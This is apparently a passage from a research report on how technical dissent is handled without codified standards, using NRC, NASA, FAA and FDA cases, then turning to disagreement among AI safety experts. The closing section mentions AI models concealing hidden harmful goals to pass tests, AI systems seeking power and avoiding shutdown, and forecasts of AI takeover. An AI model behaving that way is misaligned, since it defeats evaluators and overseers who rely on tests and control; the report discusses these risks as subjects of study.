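Four opinions filed in 2017 and 2018 can be sorted by outcome. Two concern Cooper and Palo Verde (where Pruett's two filings went to a single panel). A third concerns Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington State, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed a safety finding about mishandled radioactive material. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, the filer gave two dozen specific reasons why the inspection report did not support closing it. Lochbaum reports that the panel found the closure lacked proper justification. The panel did not accept every complaint, though. The NRC's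 *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) shows, for example, that the members rejected a complaint that inspectors had left out who identified a problem, because the members could work it out from the inspection report.

Operators at the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi failed to verify that they had a backup way to cool a shut-down reactor. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff rated this as having very low safety significance. In the agency's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-009*, the filer argues that its computer model could not represent failures running through a whole operations department, and that the staff should have used another method. The panel thought the model was the best approach. It agreed that the staff had not completely followed their procedure after the filer withdrew support for the rating, but noted that the case had reached the right decision-maker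 anyway.

| Plant | Main kind of dispute | Objection | What the panel concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Applicability | Inspectors cited the owner for things no rule required | Agreed at least in part on four of five violations |
| Columbia Generating Station | Conformity | The inspection report did not justify closing a safety finding | Agreed overall, but rejected some of the filer's points |
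| Palo Verde | Applicability and adequacy | The approvals ignored limits on running with one generator | Criticized the review, but a majority backed the approvals |
| Grand Gulf | Hazard | The event was more dangerous than its rating | Found a procedural lapse, but upheld the rating |

In these four cases, filers did better when they asked whether someone had met a written condition than when they asked whether a risk was acceptable, as the second premise would predict. The cases are weak evidence at most. All four come from one NRC region within about two years, and Lochbaum publicized three of them because he thought the agency had behaved badly.

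### Foam on the space shuttle

The requirement that NASA failed to meet before it lost *Columbia* was clear. The shuttle's specification allowed no debris to come off the critical zone of the external fuel tank during launch, apart from normal erosion of the insulation by heating. Designers were strict because the heat shield was fragile. They had required it to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paper clip falling off a table.

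Foam insulation came off in flight despite the debris requirement. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and debris caused some damage on every flight that followed. The accident investigation board found that managers gradually came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the rocket boosters of the shuttle *Atlantis*. Managers ordered a study but let the next flights go ahead before it was finished. Nobody had to argue that the requirement was wrong, because in practice managers waived it flight by flight, treating each safe return as a reason to fly again.

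*Columbia* launched in January 2003, and film showed foam striking its left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers asked whether the pictures were mandatory, but the engineers needed the pictures to learn how bad the damage was, and they could not show that the pictures were mandatory without knowing that. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort to get them. The managers' main reason was that earlier foam strikes had not endangered a crew.

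The board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove it is safe. Engineers had been in the same position the night before *Challenger* launched in 1986. The written requirement put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly with foam coming off, but by 2003 managers had moved it onto those who were worried.

This is why the board wanted its independent engineering authority to control waivers. The authority would also decide what counts as an anomaly and verify separately that a shuttle was ready to launch. The shuttle had 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

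By June 2006, when managers were reviewing whether *Discovery* was ready for mission STS-121, NASA had strengthened the independence of its engineering and safety chiefs. The worry was again foam, this time from the ice/frost ramps, which cover brackets on the outside of the tank. NASA rated the ramps in the worst category on its hazard scale, meaning that a catastrophic outcome was "probable" over the life of the program. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, both used their independence to record that they were "no-go" for launch.

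Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged the heat shield, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them, so he was risking a vehicle and the program but probably not seven lives. Waiting would also crowd the remaining flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, which he expected to create dangerous schedule pressure. Scolese and O'Connor did not take their objection further because they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station.

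*Discovery* flew in July and returned safely. That is weak evidence about who was right, because a loss that is probable over many flights can still be unlikely on any one of them.

The hazard scale gave Scolese and O'Connor a shared and serious reason to say no. It did not include the option of taking refuge on the space station or the consequences of delay, so Griffin could not decide from it alone whether to fly. Unlike in the *Columbia* case, the objectors dissented in writing at the review, and Griffin, as head of the agency, accepted the risk under his own name.

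### Rudder cables on the 737 MAX

When a jet engine's rotor breaks apart, fragments can fly out through the casing. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 disabled the plane's hydraulic controls, and more than 100 people died when it crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. A federal regulation requires aircraft designers to take precautions to "minimize the hazards" of a rotor failure. After Sioux City, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave manufacturers more detailed guidance on how to do so.

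While the FAA was certifying Boeing's 737 MAX, several of its technical specialists thought the plane did not comply. Fragments from one of its engines might cut the cables that move the rudder. Pilots need the rudder most when they have just lost an engine, because the remaining one pushes the plane to one side. Boeing answered that a redesign would be impractical and that earlier 737s, with a similar layout, had a good service record. FAA managers accepted Boeing's position over the specialists' objections, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft. (Neither of the two MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, involved these cables.)

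Nobody could settle this apparent conformity dispute by measurement, as they could a dispute over a 20 mm wall, because much of it depended on the meaning of "minimize". That word is open to interpretation in the same way as "reasonably practicable" in British law. The specialists could argue that Boeing had not minimized the danger while a feasible protection was missing, and the managers could argue that Boeing had done what was practical for a design of that age. Someone had to choose a reading, and the managers had the authority to do so.

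### "Substantial evidence" at the FDA

US law requires a company to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works, and defines that evidence in terms of adequate and well-controlled investigations. For serious diseases, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval based on a drug's effect on a substitute measure, such as a laboratory result, if that effect is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

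In 2016, the FDA was considering eteplirsen, a Sarepta Therapeutics drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with the disease make almost none of the protein dystrophin, so their muscles waste away. In biopsies from 12 boys, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks of treatment. Outside advisers had voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval before these results were available.

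Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that had reviewed it, appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. Both accepted that the drug raised dystrophin a little. Woodcock thought the increase was reasonably likely to help patients, but Unger thought it was far too small. The law doesn't specify an amount of dystrophin that would have settled the dispute.

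A review board led by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, examined the dispute. According to its report, Woodcock had also said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that it needed money for its research. A company's need for money is not evidence that its drug works. Robert Califf, the Commissioner, let the approval stand in September 2016. He focused on whether Woodcock had considered the evidence through a proper process, and he deferred to her judgment on the science.

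Like Califf, the person at the top of an appeals process often checks the procedure and leaves the substance to the official below. The drawback is that an appeal can go all the way up without anyone redoing the scientific judgment that the dissenter objected to.

### What is left for a dissent process

A codified technical standard is not enough to settle a dispute. The foam requirement was precise, but NASA flew without meeting it. The terms "minimize" and "substantial evidence" were binding, but whoever applied them had to judge what satisfied them. In all four disputes outside the NRC, officials with authority over the decision chose to accept a risk or one reading of the requirement.

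The standards were still useful. The foam specification allowed the *Columbia* board to show how far practice had drifted from it. Unger could appeal on a definite question, and anyone who reads the file can find where he and Woodcock disagreed. A standard seems to help make an exception visible. The procedure determines whether a senior official must then take responsibility for the exception, which is the difference between *Columbia* in 2003 and STS-121 in 2006.

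A defender of the second premise can fairly object that the sample is biased, because disputes become famous when something goes wrong. If two engineers disagree about a wall thickness, one of them looks it up in the standard and nobody files anything. Harrison notes that nobody can measure how many disagreements end this way. It could easily be most of them, and written standards may be the main reason they get settled.

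But this defense describes a benefit to ordinary engineering work, before any formal dissent begins. If engineers use standards to settle the easy disagreements informally, then the ones that reach a panel are mainly those the standards did not settle. The NRC's panels have been handling such cases for decades, slowly and with mixed reviews.

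## When no written standard applies, how have disputes been settled?

If a dissent process needs a codified technical standard, it should work worst on questions the codes don't cover. Nuclear and space engineers have had several disputes over such questions, including disputes about cold rubber seals, cracked tubes, a new kind of wall and a damaged heat shield. In each case they had many written rules, but none that answered the question in dispute.

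### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. On January 27, 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch of *Challenger* put the joints at around 30°F. Cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap, and Thiokol's engineers feared that hot gas would get past the seals. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, the company recommended against launching below 53°F.

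NASA had no written temperature limit for the joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had already checked the cold against the limits that did exist. He testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had looked at the temperatures of the recovery batteries and a fuel service module, and had told a 2:00 meeting that nothing on the boosters prevented a launch.

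Thiokol's 53°F was the joint temperature on the coldest previous launch, not a measured threshold, so the engineers were in effect asking NASA to stay within its experience. Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The engineers' data also complicated their case, because gas had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

Thiokol asked for about five minutes to talk privately. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the break lasted about half an hour. When Thiokol's managers came back, they said the temperature data were inconclusive and therefore recommended launching.

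That "therefore" only makes sense if opponents of a launch must prove it is dangerous. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told the commission that the company was used to proving it was ready to fly. That night it tried to prove the booster would not work, and couldn't. Under the usual burden of proof, inconclusive data would have kept *Challenger* on the ground.

Hot gas burned through a joint in the right booster the next morning, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that those who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation, or that its engineers still opposed the launch. It thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. So the engineers lacked both a temperature limit and a way to reach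 the people making the final decision, and it is hard to tell which would have helped more.

Their evidence was also stronger than it looked that night. They had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which were spread across warm and cold days. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. This doesn't show what would happen at 30°F, but it is a good reason to worry, and finding it required only a complete list of flights, not a written standard or a new experiment.

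### Cracked tubes in steam generators

Many nuclear plants pump hot, radioactive water from the reactor through thousands of thin metal tubes, which boil clean water on the other side. The tubes corrode and crack. Plant owners traditionally had to repair or plug a tube if a defect went more than 40% of the way through its wall, but inspectors could not reliably measure the depth of some fine cracks. The NRC therefore accepted a different test for these cracks, in which inspectors pass an electrical probe through the tube and the owner repairs the tube if the signal exceeds a set voltage.

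Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the NRC, thought the voltage limit was unsafe. If a steam pipe broke, the pressure outside the tubes would suddenly drop, and he feared that cracked tubes would leak and damage the tubes around them. The limit could not settle this adequacy dispute because Hopenfeld was disputing the limit itself. The adequacy dispute depended on a hazard dispute about how cracks behave when pressure drops violently, and nobody had a good model of that.

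The NRC took years to organize a hearing. A catalog entry, the NRC's *Forwards Ref 1 re professional opinion concerning voltage-based interim repair criteria* (2024), links a professional opinion on the voltage criteria to an August 1994 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the agency's standing panel of outside experts. A letter from the ACRS cites a June 1997 memo that the head of the NRC's staff sent the commissioners about Hopenfeld's dissent. The ACRS then set up a special subcommittee, which met in October 2000 and finished its report, the ACRS's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria* (2001), the following February.

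The subcommittee resembled a court more than most NRC panels do. The ACRS transcript of its second day lists Hopenfeld, three consultants, including two professors, and more than a dozen other participants, many of them NRC staff. The full committee also heard from Hopenfeld and the staff before it endorsed the report. One member, William Shack, took no part in its deliberations, according to the ACRS.

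The subcommittee decided what to do about the tubes without deciding how the cracks would behave. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's letter summarizing its answer, the voltage criteria and the monitoring program could adequately protect the public, and the agency did not need to act immediately. But the staff needed to understand better what happens during a loss of pressure and how it could make the damage worse.

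This is a sensible way to handle an open question, but it put the burden of proof on Hopenfeld. The voltage criteria stayed in force while the staff studied a process they did not fully understand. A subcommittee that put the burden on the staff could have accepted the same facts and suspended the criteria until the research was done.

The research took so long that in May 2004 the ACRS (2004) was still reviewing the staff's progress on the issues in the report. In November it wrote again to explain some of its points about severe accidents. No plant has had the accident Hopenfeld described. A tube did fail at the Indian Point plant in New York in February 2000, but the crack was in a U-shaped bend, where the voltage criteria did not apply.

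Michael Peck, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, filed a dissent about new evidence on earthquake faults near California's Diablo Canyon plant. Regulators have developed structured ways of consulting experts about this kind of uncertainty.

### A wall that no code covered

A shield building surrounds the steel containment vessel of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. The building has to withstand earthquakes, tornado debris and aircraft impact while supporting a tank with about 7 million pounds of cooling water. Westinghouse first designed it in ordinary reinforced concrete, then changed most of the wall to concrete sandwiched between two steel plates, three feet thick in all. American nuclear builders had never used such walls, and no US code covered them. Westinghouse used ACI 349, the American Concrete Institute's code for reinforced concrete in nuclear plants, as a guide.

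In October 2009, the NRC told Westinghouse to change the design, mainly because nothing tied the two steel plates together. According to the NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2012-002*, John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the agency, played a key role in making this case. Westinghouse thickened the plates and added steel tie bars between them. It spaced the bars about one-sixth of the wall's thickness apart in the 40% of the wall with the highest loads, and about half the thickness apart elsewhere.

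Engineers at Purdue University then tested both versions for ductility, a structure's ability to bend and stretch a long way before it breaks. The usual measure is the displacement at failure divided by the displacement at which the steel begins to yield, so a wall that yields at 1 cm and fails at 3 cm has a ductility ratio of 3. The closely tied version passed, but the widely tied version broke suddenly when the load pushed across the wall, so it missed the ductility target that Westinghouse itself had proposed.

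No code applied, but Westinghouse had named a test and a passing mark in advance, and its wall had failed. That could have settled the dispute, but in September 2010 Westinghouse argued that the widely tied regions did not need to be ductile because, in an extreme earthquake, the closely tied regions would yield first and limit the load on the rest of the wall. NRC staff accepted this argument, and Ma refused to concur.

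Ma (2010), in *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package*, argued that nobody could predict the loads on such an irregular building very accurately, especially the twisting loads, and that nobody had tested the new wall under them. Engineers make structures ductile to protect them from loads they fail to predict, so a low predicted load is a poor reason to leave the ductility out.

Two of the NRC's consultants, Thomas Hsu and Y.L. Mo, agreed and gave an example from Miami. In the 1970s, a company made concrete beams without the usual steel stirrups and showed in tests that the beams could carry the expected loads. A roof made from them collapsed on a stormy night. Workers had welded the ends of the beams to supports, which pulled and bent the beams in ways the tests had not included.

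Thomas Bergman, who ran the engineering division in the NRC's new reactors office, replied that the wall would not begin to yield in the earthquake that the regulations required it to withstand. Westinghouse had also analyzed loads about three times as large and found that the regions with widely spaced ties stayed well below their breaking strength. Bergman agreed that Ma's changes would make the building more robust, but disagreed that the regulations required them. The concrete code was not written for steel-concrete walls and was not legally binding.

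The other consultants did not resolve the matter. Frank Vecchio wanted the ties spaced more closely, but acknowledged that engineers around the world had no generally accepted test of adequate ductility. Vecchio suggested that the wall should survive three cycles at three times its yield displacement while losing at most 20% of its strength, a milder version of a proposal from New Zealand. Others thought the concrete code gave no basis for insisting on ductility in the regions with widely spaced ties, because the loads there were so low.

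In October 2009, Westinghouse had to show the NRC that its wall would hold together. By the time Bergman replied to Ma a year later, the burden of proof had moved to Ma, who had to show that Westinghouse's analysis was wrong. Ma doubted the general-purpose computer programs that Westinghouse had used, and Bergman answered that the agency had no basis for rejecting the results without specific information that they were materially wrong.

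The burden became heavier after the NRC certified the design in a regulation in late 2011. Ma filed a differing professional opinion in July 2012. The panel that reviewed it was told to consider whether his case was strong enough to justify starting to change the regulation, under rules that make certified designs hard to reopen. It hired two outside experts and reported in February 2014 that the building met the agency's requirements. One panel member agreed with Ma that nobody had shown the wall could stop an aircraft in cold weather.

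Ma lost again before the office director and appealed. The engineers who advised on the appeal were to check whether the earlier answers were reasonable, not to repeat the review. Even so, they could not find out how Westinghouse's earthquake analysis had distributed the forces over the building's height, or whether anyone had checked the results against a more accurate method. In February 2017, Victor McCree, then head of the NRC's staff, upheld the decision but ordered three further checks, including one on each of these points. The case had taken four years and seven months. McCree wrote that the lack of an approved US code had complicated it.

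Other regulators also wanted more evidence about the walls. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, made justifying the walls a formal issue that Westinghouse had to resolve before approval, and closed the issue in March 2017, according to its *GDA close-out for the AP1000® reactor* (2017). Two AP1000s have been running at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, one since 2023 and the other since 2024. No severe earthquake or aircraft has struck either building, so their good record provides little evidence about Ma's objection.

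Ma got part of what he wanted. Bergman credited him and his colleagues with improving the safety of the original design, and listed the tie bars, thicker plates, better connections and a new roof structure. They achieved this when no code covered the wall and Westinghouse still needed the NRC's approval.

### The Artemis II heat shield

In December 2022, NASA's Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, with pieces missing from its heat shield. The shield is designed to char and wear away gradually. Investigators concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it while the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and came down again. The capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, had a similar shield.

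NASA decided to keep the heat shield and change the route home. According to New Space Economy, this cut the time in hot plasma from about 14 minutes to about 8 and reduced the gentle heating that lets gas build up. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Howard Hu, who managed the Orion program, said the capsule might still lose some charred material, but less than on Artemis I.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, thought NASA did not understand the problem well enough to fly people. According to TechSpot, he called NASA's model "simplistic" because it could show when a crack would start but not the stresses that make it grow. He also noted that NASA had once put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and then lost two in 135 flights. Critics suspected that the schedule was driving the decision. One told Scientific American that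 NASA knew how to make a different shield, but using one would have caused more delay.

Camarda no longer worked for NASA and could not use its Formal Dissent process. AccuWeather reported that he had spent months trying, without success, to get the agency's leaders to act on his warnings. Outsiders also had trouble judging NASA's reasons, because the agency had heavily redacted the public version of an independent review.

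Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, arranged a meeting that was closer to a hearing. In January 2026, NASA's engineers met several of the outside critics for more than three hours, with two reporters present. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* describes the meeting. Isaacman approved the flight afterward, though Camarda still disagreed.

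NASA's engineers had also exposed the structure underneath the shield to extreme heat for up to 10 minutes, and concluded that the crew would survive even if part of the shield failed. NASA therefore did not need to win the argument about crack growth. Managers could accept the engineers' conclusion without agreeing on how likely the damage was, as they could with the plan to shelter the STS-121 crew on the space station. But the critics would have to trust the new tests instead of the crack model, and the reliability of those tests depends on how well the engineers guessed the way the shield will fail.

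The astronauts returned safely in April 2026, which does little to settle the dispute. Camarda and other critics had not thought a disaster was likely. If they put the risk at 1 in 20 and NASA at 1 in 1,000, the probability of a safe return was 95% by their estimate and 99.9% by NASA's, so the landing favors NASA's estimate by a factor of only about 1.05. The recovered shield is a much better test, because engineers can compare the actual cracks with those the model predicted.

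### When the burden of proof decides

The four disputes had different kinds of gap and very different procedures.

| Dispute | What no rule could settle | How officials decided | Time taken | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | How cold the booster joints could safely get | Managers reversed their engineers' advice during a teleconference | One evening | A joint failed and seven people died |
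| Steam generator tubes | How cracks behave in a sudden loss of pressure | An expert subcommittee heard both sides | At least six years | Studies continued, and no such accident has occurred |
| AP1000 shield building | Whether the whole wall had to be ductile | A panel, an office director and an appeal | Over four and a half years for the formal opinion | No severe earthquake or impact has tested it |
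| Artemis II | How cracks grow in the heat shield | The Administrator met the critics, then decided | About three years from the first damage | The crew returned safely |

In all of these cases, someone had to act before the evidence was conclusive. Suppose a manager will accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is compatible with anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The outcome then depends on who has to prove their case. If the people who want to go ahead must show that the risk is below the limit, the project stops, because the risk might be 1 in 100. If the objectors must show that it is above the limit, the project goes ahead, because the risk might be 1 in 10,000.

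*Challenger* is the clearest real example, since Thiokol gave the inconclusive data as its reason to launch. The AP1000 dispute is a less dramatic example, and the evidence in it changed along with the burden of proof. By late 2010, the NRC had test results and analyses it lacked in 2009, so Ma might have lost under either rule. But he argued that the analyses could not anticipate every load, and it is very hard to prove that a specific unanticipated load exists.

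A company or agency can set the burden of proof before it knows anything about a particular dispute. The choice depends mainly on which mistake is worse. Delaying a shuttle launch for a warmer day does far less harm than losing the shuttle, so NASA had good reason to make Thiokol prove that the boosters were ready. Replacing a nearly finished heat shield or reopening a certified reactor design costs much more than a launch delay, and if any unanswered question could force such a change, almost any objector would have a veto.

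The side with the burden of proof often looked for a narrower question it could answer. Westinghouse argued that the part of the wall with widely spaced ties would never carry enough load to break. NASA argued that the capsule could survive some damage to its heat shield. Both arguments could hold even if the objector was right about the material, because they relied on a margin of safety. The other side could challenge the size of that margin with calculations and tests.

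These cases count against the view that dissent without a codified standard must become noise or a veto. None of the objections stopped a decision indefinitely. The *Challenger* engineers' objection came closest to being noise. In the other three cases, senior officials answered the objection on technical grounds, and both NRC cases led to further work.

The objectors lost the main point in all four cases. A defender of codified standards could argue that when no rule constrains officials, they may find reasons for what they already wanted to do. That may be part of the explanation, and the shifting burden in Ma's case fits it. But some of the objectors may have lost because they were wrong, and later events show who was right only in the *Challenger* case.

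The engineers in these disputes also agreed on a great deal without needing a code. Ma and Westinghouse both accepted that breaking a piece of wall in a laboratory would give relevant evidence. Camarda and NASA both accepted that cracks and trapped gas were the problem. The cases suggest that people can argue productively without a written limit if they share methods of testing. They provide much less evidence about disputes in which people can't agree on what to test.

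### Dissent as a source of standards

Ma's dispute also suggests that dissenters may be able to help create the standard they lack. Builders of concrete structures have often learned from failures. Hsu and Mo report that the American Concrete Institute began requiring a minimum amount of steel reinforcement against shear after roofs collapsed at two US Air Force warehouses in 1955 and 1956. South Florida banned beams without stirrups after several roof collapses in Miami. An engineer who raises such a problem early could help prevent a collapse.

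The US eventually got a code for steel-concrete walls, but Ma did not start the work on it. *Minimum Requirements and Section Detailing Provisions for Steel-Plate Composite (SC) Walls* (Bhardwaj, Varma and Malushte, 2017) explains that the American Institute of Steel Construction formed a subcommittee on this kind of construction in 2006, four years before Ma's non-concurrence. The institute published the rules in 2015 as Appendix N9 to its standard for steel structures in nuclear plants.

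Ma's objections may still have contributed to the rules, which rely on a database of tests from Japan, South Korea and the United States. Amit Varma, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, ran the Purdue tests for Westinghouse, and the NRC's criticisms helped determine what Westinghouse had to demonstrate. But this makes the code less useful as an independent standard for judging the dispute, since some of the same people and evidence probably influenced both the code and the dispute.

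Appendix N9 addressed one of Ma's objections directly. Besides his concern about brittle failures, Ma thought the panel had overestimated the wall's strength against forces along its surface, and he wanted to use the lower limit from the concrete code. The institute published the appendix in August 2015, a few months after Ma filed his appeal and well before McCree decided it. According to the NRC file, the engineers advising McCree applied the new formula to the AP1000's wall and got a strength in line with the panel's figure, which counted against Ma's objection.

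The code's answer to the main objection is less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe requirements for the size and spacing of ties, partly to stop the wall from splitting through its thickness and partly to strengthen it against loads across it. The code distinguishes "yielding" ties from "nonyielding" ones and accounts for the difference in design. It therefore addresses how the ties behave, as Ma had wanted, but its provision for nonyielding ties suggests that it doesn't adopt his principle that every part of the wall must be ductile.

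Later experiments are similarly mixed. In one set of tests on steel-concrete beams, those with too few ties broke early and suddenly, while those with more ties were ductile, which supports Ma's view of the physics. In a separate series of ten full-scale tests, the AISC's equations estimated the strength of these walls well. But that doesn't answer Ma's complaint, which was about what happens after a load exceeds the predicted strength.

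The institute has kept revising its rules. AISC's *Specification for Safety-Related Steel Structures for Nuclear Facilities* (2018) moved the appendix into the main standard, with sections on tie requirements and on ductility ratios for sudden loads. The NRC endorsed that edition, with exceptions, in *Safety-Related Steel Structures and Steel-Plate Composite Walls for Other Than Reactor Vessels* (2021), almost 11 years after Ma's non-concurrence. The 2024 edition of AISC's specification made significant changes to the requirements for steel-plate composite structures and added an appendix on impacts.

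An engineer with Ma's objection today could ask a panel to check whether a proposed wall meets the tie requirements. If it did, the engineer would have to argue that the requirements are too weak. Settling that adequacy dispute would still require deciding how much protection a building needs against loads nobody has predicted.

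## What it means for AI safety experts to disagree about the hazards themselves

John Ma and Westinghouse at least agreed that laboratory tests of the wall were relevant. According to the argument's third premise, AI safety experts have no similar agreement to rely on because they disagree about what the dangers are.

Experts can disagree about a danger for different reasons. Sometimes they are waiting for experimental results due next year. Sometimes no feasible experiment could answer the question, and sometimes researchers have done the experiment but can't agree on whether it worked. A dissent panel can postpone its answer in the first case, but waiting won't help in the other two.

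### Questions that science cannot answer

In a 1972 essay, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but cannot answer with it. One of his examples was the effect of low doses of radiation. Large doses cause mutations in mice at a rate researchers can measure. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 1.5 millisieverts would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Weinberg wrote that detecting an increase that small with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

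Rare accidents pose the same problem. If a reactor has a chance p of a severe accident each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, engineers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. They can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but then they must identify every way the reactor can fail.

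Regulators set limits on radiation anyway. Britain's target for public doses assumes that harm is proportional to dose, which nobody can check directly at such low doses. So a codified technical standard can exist even if experts never settle the hazard, as long as someone with authority picks an assumption and makes it binding. According to the third premise, AI safety has no standard because experts disagree about the hazards, but radiation protection shows that disagreement alone doesn't prevent one.

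### Tests that nobody can check

The sociologist Harry Collins described another problem, the experimenter's regress, in *Changing Order* (1985). In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminum bars had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. They might have built bad detectors, or there might have been no waves strong enough to find. Physicists needed to know whether the waves were there to tell which detectors were good, but they needed a good detector to find that out.

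Physicists still rejected Weber's claims within about a decade. Collins thought this was largely due to persuasion and social pressure. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had ordinary good reasons. They found mistakes in his analysis and calibrated their bars by feeding in artificial pulses of known energy, which Weber's method was worse at detecting. Weber countered that a real wave might have a different shape from an artificial pulse.

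AI researchers have a similar problem with deception. Suppose a company tests a model for hidden harmful goals and finds none. The model may have none, or it may conceal them well enough to pass the test. Researchers can calibrate the test by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking colleagues who don't know what the flaw is to find it. But Weber's defense applies here too, because a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one.

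### How far apart the experts are

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts not having heard each other's arguments.

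Hearing the arguments may not help much, however. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some skeptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. Neither side moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap.

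The institute's larger panel of more than 300 experts published its first forecasts in late 2025. On average, its members gave a 23% chance that by 2030 AI would be doing things like compressing years of research into days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but transforms little.

Paul Christiano is at the alarmed end of this range. He runs the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length from three lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. He put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

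In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, companies will have AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. If AI improves that quickly, he thinks developers will probably lose control of it as it does. He argues that slowing down at that stage would be painful because the companies' security is too weak to keep others from stealing the models or the methods behind them. He also doubts that risk assessment is mature enough for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong. He would have companies pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.

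Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the other side in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly without anyone treating them as a separate species. In September 2026, Narayanan applied this view to new data from the AI company Anthropic on how much of its research AI was doing. He argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects humans to keep doing whatever work between tasks can't be specified well enough to hand over. Even if AI did start improving itself, he thinks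 bottlenecks in the outside world would hold it back.

Some people accept parts of both views. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that AI is improving itself but that this won't cause a sudden takeoff. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that the alarmed view combines separate claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and social upheaval, and that each claim has one part about direction and another about speed and scale. Someone can therefore accept a claim about the direction of AI development while rejecting the speed it predicts.

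More data could settle parts of this dispute. Christiano's forecast has a date, and three uneventful years at full speed would shift the odds by a factor of about two toward a skeptic who had put the risk at 1%. But that is too late for a dissenter who needs an answer before next month's release, and evidence that arrives sooner is easier to explain away. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them. They were unimpressed by readers who moved toward the normal-technology view because one new model was disappointing.

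For anyone who has to decide now, the chance of an AI takeover is close to a trans-scientific question, one that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. But staff at AI companies will more often object to a specific test, safeguard or release, and experts who disagree widely about the chance of a takeover can still agree on what would count as evidence in those cases.

### The zone of ambiguity

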